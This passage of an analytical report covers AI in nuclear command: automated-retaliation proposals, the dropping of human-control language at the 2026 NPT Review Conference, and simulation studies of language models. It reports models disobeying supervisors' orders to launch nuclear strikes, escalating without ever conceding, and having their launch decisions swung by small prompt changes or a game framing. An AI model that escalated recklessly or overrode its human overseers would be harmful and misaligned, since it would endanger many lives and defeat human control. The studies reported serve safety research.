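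Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their title suggested. They discussed three alternatives and found drawbacks in each: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, and American missiles placed close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They also admitted that AI fails often and that it cannot practise nuclear war the way a program practises the board game Go. Their main concern was the shrinking time for a decision, whatever the solution.

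O'Brien replied a month later that they had exaggerated the problem. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic weapon that glides to its target after a rocket launches it, takes longer than an ordinary intercontinental missile to fly a long route. It would therefore give a president more time, though less idea of where it would land. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades.

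O'Brien's second reply is that both players in Go can see every piece on the board, but information in a war is unreliable. Before a war, an enemy would try to feed American sensors false data, and once fighting started it would attack the sensors and their communication links. People would struggle in those conditions too, but O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better. He prefers to protect the president's ability to give orders, with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarine captains could also carry sealed instructions for use if the government is gone. Depp and Scharre would likewise strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike.

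The comparison with Perimeter also weakens the case for the proposal. Depp and Scharre explain that the Soviet system was meant to let leaders wait, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. According to Colonel Yarynich, it also checked for actual nuclear explosions. The proposed American system would have to respond to signs of incoming missiles, since it is meant to act before the missiles disable the command system. A false alarm that would not have triggered Perimeter could therefore start a war.

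An automatic threat can also help an aggressor, as another article in War on the Rocks points out. A government could seize territory and announce that any attempt to take it back would trigger a nuclear response.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument holds only if Russia or China might really expect to escape retaliation, despite the American submarines at sea, and if automation would reduce this danger by more than it increased the risk of an accidental launch. They described new Russian weapons in detail and said much less about Chinese ones, and they offered no direct evidence that either government believed it could escape retaliation. Their system would make "its own assessment of the inbound threat", so a machine would determine whether the president's conditions for a response had been met. That is very hard to reconcile with Guterres's demand, although they could say that a human would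 still decide because the president would have chosen the responses beforehand. Few people have taken up the idea, and in 2025 Lin wrote that there was no serious proposal to give a computer the launch decision.

### When the last step is the only human one

Requiring a person to make the final decision would rule out the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but might not prevent much else. Lin imagines a chain of command with no people between the satellites and radars and the president, who receives a confident recommendation and then decides. This would technically count as having a human in the loop, but the president would know only what the software had provided.

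Real systems would probably have people at several points, but small changes to the information could still add up. Depp and Scharre give the example of a program that recognises when a missile is being fuelled. It could label the image "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" already contains a conclusion. If another program then summarises the analyst's report and a third uses the summary to rank the president's options, the original doubt may be gone by the time anyone briefs the president, even if people approved every step.

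John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks agreement on keeping humans in charge of the launch has distracted governments from this problem. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. An image-recognition program in a conventional unit, or a chatbot that helps a staff officer draft an assessment, could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing AI was involved. An enemy could also exploit these networks, for example with a faked recording of a leader. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

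Disclosure would first require agreement on what counts as AI. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes simpler forms of AI as already in use in American early-warning sensors. The two statements may be compatible if Shanahan meant only newer systems, but a president who asked whether AI had shaped a warning could be told yes or no, depending on the definition used.

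Some dangers come from AI used outside nuclear command. Lin describes an AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear attack was coming. The AI would then have helped cause a crisis even if humans had perfect control over every nuclear weapon.

*Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, sets out what real control would require. Leaders must understand the systems they use, be able to challenge the results, have independent assessments, and keep enough time and authority to reject the machine's advice. A president with ten minutes to decide might not have enough time even without AI. Lin points out that a country could reduce this pressure by getting rid of its missiles in silos, though he does not take a position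 on whether the United States should. A rule about software is therefore of limited help to a government that plans to launch on warning.

This objection also has a weakness, because leaders have always depended on information that other people selected. In the case of the Aleksandrovsk, human analysts missed the connection. Critics would have to show that AI makes such failures more common or harder to catch, and there are reasons to think it could. Several agencies might use the same model and make the same mistake, which would look like independent agreement. A commander can also question an analyst about a judgement, but Lin explains that people generally cannot understand the internal workings of an advanced AI system. Depp and Scharre cite the American Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, with humans in the loop both times. These incidents show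 that a person's approval can be a poor safeguard, but they don't show how often this happens.

None of these critics rejects Guterres's demand. Shanahan considers a ban on automated launch one of the easier things to agree on, and wants leaders to affirm human oversight of every aspect of using nuclear weapons. The critics object to the narrow version of the rule, which would let a government automate everything except the president's final decision.

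### If human leaders are the danger

Abolitionists question whether human control is reassuring. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, treats AI as adding to a danger that people created and still maintain. ICAN's *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks* describes new technologies as "another layer of risk" on top of one that was already unacceptable, and warns of nuclear use by intent, accident or miscalculation. A rule requiring human control would not prevent intentional use, because a leader who deliberately starts a nuclear war is already exercising that control.

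In an editorial for Reaching Critical Will during the 2026 conference, Acheson similarly blames governments, describing nuclear-armed states that threaten to use their weapons, fight wars and enlarge their arsenals while calling themselves responsible. Human beings made all of those decisions. The vetting that Lin would like to improve with AI also leaves a gap in human control, because it covers the officers who handle American nuclear weapons but not the president, who can order their use.

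Calling humans the hazard is in some tension with another argument against AI in nuclear weapons. Parke (2023), who directs ICAN, points to past near-misses in which a person trusted their own judgement over a machine. An abolitionist can consistently want a sceptical officer at the radar screen and also fear the president, because the people who doubted a warning were not necessarily the people who could order a war. But each story about a sensible officer makes human control sound safer, which makes it harder to argue that humans are the hazard.

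Abolitionists also worry that safety rules make nuclear weapons look acceptable. In Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), César Jaramillo, a member of the Pugwash Council, considers measures to reduce nuclear risk valuable. But he warns that they could become a substitute for disarmament and let nuclear-armed states "appear responsible" while they keep their arsenals indefinitely. Jaramillo is writing about risk reduction in general, but his warning also fits a promise of human control, because a government can make one with almost no effort and sound reassuring without giving up any warheads.

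To show that such a rule does harm, abolitionists would need evidence that governments disarm less because they have adopted safety measures. The Cold War provides some evidence against this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, a few weeks before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1971 they agreed on measures to prevent accidental nuclear war, and the following year they signed their first limits on strategic weapons. These examples show that safety measures and arms control can go together, though they do not prove that one leads to the other. Abolitionists could answer that both countries kept building warheads for years afterwards.

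In practice, the campaigners also want the rule. Reaching Critical Will supported the General Assembly's resolution despite its gaps. The doctors' organisation IPPNW went to a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026 to argue for abolition through the TPNW and a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. The firewall is stricter than Guterres's formula, though his phrase "until nuclear weapons are eliminated" partly addresses the campaigners' concern about legitimacy.

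## How the 2026 conference negotiated and dropped the AI language

Do Hung Viet, president of the NPT Review Conference, included a call for human control of nuclear weapons in his first draft on 6 May 2026 and kept it through two revisions. He removed it on 21 May, the day before the conference ended, leaving only a mention of discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The conference then broke down, mainly over Iran's nuclear programme.

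### The first three drafts

Viet released his 13-page "zero draft" in the second week of the 2026 conference. In 2022, delegates had to wait until the last week for a comparable text, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a commentary by a nuclear policy scholar who followed the 2026 talks in New York. The zero draft had 16 preambular paragraphs, which set out principles, and 91 operative paragraphs, which contained most of the commitments. Its UN document symbol is NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2, and the four revisions add Rev.1 to Rev.4.

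One paragraph of the zero draft called for maintaining effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Viet also included measures to reduce the nuclear risks of emerging technologies. According to the United Nations account of the last day, these risks included interference with communications and command systems, and the "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces", where both depend on the same equipment.

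According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many states supported the language on human control, but some thought the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command systems. Some also wanted to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Human control over "nuclear weapons" is a broad but imprecise standard. A government could claim to meet it because soldiers guard its warheads, even if software did most of the interpretation of a warning. Requiring human control over decisions to use the weapons would have ruled out that claim and made clear who had to comply. It should also have been fairly easy to accept, because all five nuclear-weapon states had already said in some form that people make these decisions.

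Viet responded to the first of these complaints in Rev.1, which he circulated on 13 May. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that paragraph 60 now referred to "the risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence". Accounts of the negotiation do not mention him adding the requirement about decisions on use.

Rev.2 followed on the evening of Sunday, 17 May. Its 93 operative paragraphs included a call for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and language on reducing the risks of AI. Viet told delegates the next morning that the text was his best effort to capture "areas of emerging consensus", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). He evidently still thought the parties might agree on human control.

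| Draft | Date | Human control | Emerging technologies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft | 6 May | Effective control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures to reduce risks, including entanglement and interference with command systems |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | Apparently kept | Risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures to reduce the risks of AI |
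| Rev.3 | 21 May | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits, as in Rev.3 |

Guterres named quantum computing alongside AI on the opening day, but none of the five drafts seems to have mentioned it. It does not appear in the detailed comparisons by the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and Elbahtimy, and AI is the only technology named in the passages they quote. The phrase "emerging technologies" could have covered quantum computers, and "interference" with communications could have covered code-breaking.

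### The cut on 21 May

On Monday, 18 May, Viet tried to take the delegates through Rev.2 in public, one paragraph at a time. Russia wanted to delete the words "disarmament and" from the first paragraph, so that it would call the treaty the cornerstone of only a non-proliferation regime. South Africa wanted to replace "a safer world" with "security for all". In the afternoon, Cameroon and Mexico objected that Viet had changed "diplomatic" means to "peaceful" means, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), another automatic transcript. After two full sessions, the delegates had not finished the preamble, so they had not reached the operative paragraphs, which contained the human-control language.

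The next day Viet closed the talks to cameras, campaigners and international organisations. He circulated Rev.3 early on Thursday, 21 May. It had 45 operative paragraphs, was about half as long as Rev.2, and no longer included the call for human control.

Viet almost certainly cut the AI language in Rev.3, though accounts of the timing differ. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in InDepthNews that it was among several passages that disappeared from the final draft, which would place the cut in Rev.4. But *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), published on 21 May before Rev.4 existed, quotes the old wording from Rev.2 and the new wording from Rev.3. Elbahtimy's later list of notable deletions in Rev.4 includes the other passages Rauf mentions but not the AI language. The United Nations compared the last draft only with the first, so its account fits either date.

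The replacement was much weaker. In Rev.2, the conference would have called for human control at all times. Rev.3 listed emerging technologies as one topic among possible measures for reducing risk, and Viet asked the nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures" of this kind, adding that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". A government could have complied by attending a meeting about technology, whatever it did with its own command system. The new wording on emerging technologies also doesn't name AI, and it gives benefits the same weight as risks.

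Rev.3 also omitted Viet's call in Rev.2 for the nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". Lower alert gives leaders more time to check a warning, so this provision would arguably have done more for human control than a general call to maintain it.

Supporters had almost no opportunity to get the language back. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026) reports that Viet told delegates that morning that "divergences seem to outnumber convergences" and asked them to judge the document as a whole instead of trying to improve its paragraphs. To restore the language on human control, a state would have had to reopen a text that he was presenting as the best available compromise, with less than two days left.

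### Who wanted it removed?

Russia is the only state known to have objected. Sethi and Samudra report that it called the reference to human control unnecessary, and Rauf writes that it alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra also see a wider refusal by the nuclear-armed states in general.

The refusal came, at most, from the five nuclear-weapon states. "Nuclear-armed states" is too broad because it also includes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which had no say in the text.

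There is some circumstantial evidence against the other four members of that group:

- The United States, Britain and France had voted against Mexico's General Assembly resolution on the same subject the previous autumn, and China had abstained.
- The three Western states had complained that Mexico's text did not say enough about the benefits of AI. Viet's replacement phrase included the word "benefits", which does nothing to answer Russia's complaint that the language was unnecessary.
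- The five "worked together to methodically eliminate more specific elements" of the drafts, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

None of this shows that any of them asked Viet to remove the human-control language. Mexico's resolution was longer and more demanding, and a government could oppose it and still accept a single paragraph at the NPT conference. Japan and Australia had also wanted more about AI's benefits, so the word might have come from them or from Viet himself. Flatoff and Kimball describe the joint effort as opposing commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, and do not mention AI.

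The Western governments and China also had less reason than Russia to object, because a general call for human control would have added little to the Western pledges or to China's 2024 statement with the United States.

Rauf may therefore be right, but it is hard to prove that Russia acted alone because the language disappeared during the closed part of the talks. Viet had been receiving comments in private meetings and in writing since before Rev.2. Another nuclear-weapon state could have asked him to remove the paragraph without outsiders knowing, or stayed silent and let Russia take the blame. Elbahtimy thought the change would satisfy "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", in the plural, but did not name any. There is good evidence that Russia objected, but only weak evidence that any other state did.

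Sethi and Samudra's explanation of the motive is even weaker. They believe the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations, but no state has offered to trade it for anything. Russia's stated reason is also consistent with what it had told the First Committee, where it called a similar commitment premature and said the terms were undefined.

A passage could survive a nuclear-weapon state's objection. The United States criticised the paragraphs on the nuclear test ban throughout the conference and tried to remove language supporting the treaty. The paragraphs survived because most of the other parties defended them, and the final draft still stressed that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the ban. Thirty-eight states had endorsed a joint statement on the ban, and the parties had supported it at earlier Review Conferences, whereas they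 had never agreed on a text about human control.

The general push to shorten the document probably also hurt the AI language. China told the plenary on 18 May that everyone should make deletions and set disputes aside. When Viet cut the operative paragraphs by half, a new commitment that Russia opposed was easier to drop than an old one with organised defenders. The supporters of human control were also defending older causes, including disarmament itself, and losing ground on several of them.

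### Why the conference failed

Viet circulated Rev.4, which was only eight pages long, at about midnight as the last day began. One paragraph was in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not settled. Most of it was about states that fail to meet their safeguards obligations, but it ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

In the zero draft, Viet had named Iran as a proliferation concern but also noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran objected to the criticism, and the United States to the passage on the attacks. In Rev.1, he replaced the direct reference to the attacks with a general warning against attacking peaceful nuclear facilities, and expressed support for a diplomatic solution. Iran still refused any mention of concerns about its programme. In Rev.3, he dropped the support for diplomacy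 and added the sentence about what Iran can never do.

That sentence largely repeated the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons that Iran, like every other non-nuclear-weapon state, had made when it joined the treaty. But no other country was singled out in this way, and the United States and Israel had bombed Iran twice in the previous year. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously to Flatoff and Kimball, the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and complained that the earlier passage on the attacks had been removed.

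This left Viet without a version that both Iran and the United States would accept. Iran was expected to object if the draft kept the sentence, and the United States was expected to object if it didn't. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that a president can table a text anyway, which forces the remaining opponents to block it publicly. But after consulting delegations all day, Viet reopened the plenary at about five o'clock and announced that he would not put the document forward because the conference could not agree.

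Viet later said that no one had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was none. This was accurate as to procedure, since no state had to object formally, and it let him stay neutral between Washington and Tehran. But the American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept Rev.4, and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate said the two nuclear-armed countries that had attacked Iran were misusing the conference to distort reality. Russia regretted that Viet had not tabled the draft.

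### The other disputes

Viet called Iran "a very important reason" for the failure but said there were difficulties in more than one section. Several governments had reason to dislike Rev.4 even without the Iran dispute.

Viet removed the paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupies. Both deletions apparently followed Russian objections. Russia had said about North Korea that "this issue is closed". South Korea, Japan and some European governments were unhappy.

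The early drafts had a paragraph on nuclear sharing, in which one state bases nuclear weapons in another or promises to defend it with them. NATO members opposed the paragraph from the start, and Viet removed it in Rev.4.

The first drafts recognised the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra report that "any use" became "the use" in Rev.3 and "nuclear war" in Rev.4. The American delegation had suggested that not every use would be catastrophic. In its closing statement, Mexico complained that the new wording trivialised the use of nuclear weapons, and pointed out that the evidence of their effects comes from two bombs and thousands of tests, not from a nuclear war.

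Under the last draft, the nuclear-weapon states would have agreed to little more than "constructive dialogue", which the draft said could help future arms control talks. Viet had dropped both the call for the United States and Russia to keep observing New START's limits and the language criticising the growth and modernisation of arsenals.

Elbahtimy thinks any of several unresolved differences could have prevented agreement on the text. He also noticed that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had stopped caring much whether the parties adopted the text. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reports that many delegations expressed concerns about the draft in their closing remarks.

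AI was not among the disputes that decided the last day. The human-control language had been dropped a day before Viet gave up, and restoring it would not have helped the United States and Iran agree. If they had agreed on Iran, the parties would at best have adopted a document that mentioned discussions on emerging technologies, without the human-control language.

The collapse did deprive supporters of human control of a chance to question the nuclear-weapon states. In Rev.3, Viet had proposed that each Review Conference hold a session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states, in which other parties could question it about its national report. The UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. A government could have asked Russia what it means by people having a "decisive role" in nuclear weapons, or asked the United States which software helps to inform the president.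 In Rev.4 he limited the plan to the next review cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", but other states could still have asked questions there.

After Viet announced the failure, the United States proposed adopting this part of the draft as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia rejected it, and China said the parties could not pick one piece out of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

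### Reactions

Viet and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, did not start their press conference until nine that evening, according to UN Geneva (2026). Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". He had joked in the hall that his aim was "to make everyone equally unhappy" and that he had made some progress. The Arms Control Association reports that less than two weeks later he told its annual meeting that the failure was "not surprising". These judgements are compatible because he had warned before the conference that another failure could damage the treaty's credibility.

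Nakamitsu stressed that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force without an outcome document. She reminded the nuclear-weapon states of their duty to disarm and urged all parties to take the three failures "very seriously". The United Nations summary of her remarks includes nothing about the lost language on human control.

The UN's account of the closing day contains no reaction from Guterres, whose office Nakamitsu represented. On 27 April he had asked the delegates to prepare the treaty to evolve, but they did not adopt even the weak sentence on technology that remained. In November he repeated his demand for human control, this time to the Security Council.

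Outside the UN, Kimball blamed "inattention, intransigence and incompetence" for the weakening of the treaty's foundations and called for enlightened leadership from Washington and the other nuclear powers, according to L'Orient Today. Ireland, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, said it would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, given how flexible many non-nuclear-weapon states had been.

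The parties did agree to hold preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and the next Review Conference in 2031. The Netherlands and some other states had proposed holding the conference a year earlier, but did not win enough support. Governments can raise human control again at any of the preparatory meetings, but no Review Conference could adopt it before 2031.

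## Does AI raise the risk of nuclear use? The experiments and the historical record

In the best-known simulation of a nuclear crisis played by AI, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. When other researchers asked eight AI models multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises, the models recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2 percent of the time. Neither figure estimates how likely a real nuclear war is. There is no public evidence that any state lets an AI model order a launch, and no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. The other evidence, also indirect, consists of experiments on how people treat advice from machines and a few Cold War false alarms that people caught in time.

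### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played against each of the others six times and against a copy of itself once.

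On every turn, a model did three things:

1. It assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear strikes on cities. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more extreme one.

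The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model played 14 sides, since a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

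A model chose only one of the three all-out wars: Gemini, on the fourth turn of a game in which the briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 had chosen tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his main text. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, points out that both games then ended immediately, so nobody could see how the players would have handled the accident.

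The figure for tactical use may also be too high. Payne counted a side as having used tactical nuclear weapons once it reached a certain level on the ladder of options, but two options above that level are threats to attack the enemy's homeland. If he counted by level alone, some games counted as "nuclear use" may have involved only threats.

The models' failure to concede, even when they were losing, is harder to dismiss. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 7 percent of choices. Nuclear threats did not work well, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

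### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory until one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but the scoring Payne describes has no penalty for killing civilians. The models did not have access to the numbers behind the options, but they had information from earlier turns about what had worked.

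Some of the written briefings also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that losing would mean prison or execution for their leaders and that they had to consider all options.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold on only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but on all eight it played with one. Payne concludes that time pressure can override the restraint a model learned in training, so a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. The warning is fair, but the games with deadlines also had the most frightening scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

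The rules do not fully explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a very different result when they let AI players set their own goals. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put the players in charge of two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute and let them describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war.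 The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they do not know whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. They propose running a single model through a single scenario a few hundred times, changing one of these factors at a time. This would be inexpensive and could show whether the earlier studies' results came from the models or from the design of the games.

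A third explanation is that the models learned to escalate from what people have written. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, where they don't become training data. The argument is plausible but hard to test from outside, since AI companies do not publish their training data. It also does not explain why the players in the Livermore games found a way out before they had a goal.

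### The same model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in three experiments published in 2026, with very different results:

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Recommend one of five actions to a named country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead an invented country for up to 40 turns | 64% of sides played |
| Touchent | Make one last move in a game that a launch was certain to win | 93–100% of runs |

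Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each one. A model that used one on 2 percent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. This is still far below 64 percent, so differences between the tasks must explain much of the gap.

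*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three experiments. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half of their 151 scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, but almost never recommended nuclear use.

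The models often gave inconsistent answers. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the advice might reasonably differ. Human experts did not answer the same questions, and they might have threatened nuclear use more often than the models did or disagreed among themselves just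 as much.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons against one without any, changing only the language between runs. The opponent could not retaliate, the prompt mentioned no victims, and a launch always won. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched almost every time in every language.

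A small change to the instructions had an even larger effect than the language. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its whole analysis in English, its launch rate in the same situation rose from 40 to 93 percent. The rate was 37 percent when he told it to write the analysis in Japanese but kept the rest of the prompt in English. A staff officer might easily add an instruction like this without expecting it to affect the advice.

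### The older experiments

Payne's study followed earlier work on weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback. Companies have since replaced these models with more capable ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

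In one of the few comparisons with people, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis scenario, which included no nuclear options. Payne summarises the result as models being "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Touchent quotes the original wording, which is weaker: the models' answers "can be more aggressive", and changes in the scenario affect them significantly.

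In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate. Escalation scores fell by 57 percent on average. Making the model's word choice less random reduced the scores by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

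Their nuclear result is weaker than it sounds because nuclear actions were already rare. They fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per country in each game, or about six actions in all ten games. The study also suggests a risk. If 50 words can make a model less aggressive, a different 50 can probably make it more aggressive, as League and Dawson's players became when they were given a goal.

Models may also ignore instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models acted in simulated settings. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were not safer. This would matter a great deal for a system with access to weapons, but less for a program that can only write advice.

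### What games between models cannot show

Models may treat a simulated crisis as fiction. Touchent presented his test as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that launches in a game might therefore refuse to give the same advice to a real official, or it might give that advice if the official described the crisis as an exercise, as military staffs routinely do. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

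Nobody can check the models' choices against a real nuclear war. Panda and Reddie argue that these games show how language models behave, rather than human leaders. Running more games does not solve this problem. League and Dawson compare doing so to reweighing meat on a faulty scale, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

Sometimes a model also decides the results of the players' moves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's wording then shapes both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the game. He thinks such games are useful for exposing a model's failures, but that a good result cannot show that the model is safe. This seems right, because one game is enough to show that a model can make a reckless recommendation, and even after a hundred calm games it might still make one with a different prompt.

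Most of the games also let a model's choice take effect at once, whereas real advice would first pass through analysts and commanders. The experiments don't measure how many bad recommendations would get past them, or whether a recommendation that nobody follows might still make a nuclear threat seem more normal, as Jensen and colleagues fear.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Even if an AI model never launches a weapon, it could do harm through the people it advises. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. Kimball is particularly concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

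Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting. They gave 9,000 members of the public in nine countries an identification task with help from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the helper as highly competent, according to their published summary.

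This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials more vulnerable to automation bias. But the participants were not officers and faced no consequences for wrong answers. Nuclear warning crews train for years and know the history of false alarms.

In a newer experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions, and found both too little trust in the AI and too much. On average, people gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. For this task, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones.

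This arrangement would be dangerous for nuclear warning. A few confident mistakes can be acceptable in fact-checking if more answers are right overall, but in a warning system a single one might start a war. The reduced effort is also a concern, since the people checking the system's output would look least carefully when it seemed most certain.

Professional training may not be enough to prevent this. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. The pilots generally shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A cockpit resembles a warning centre more than an online survey does, but the study was small. None of these experiments tested the officers who interpret missile warnings.

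### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

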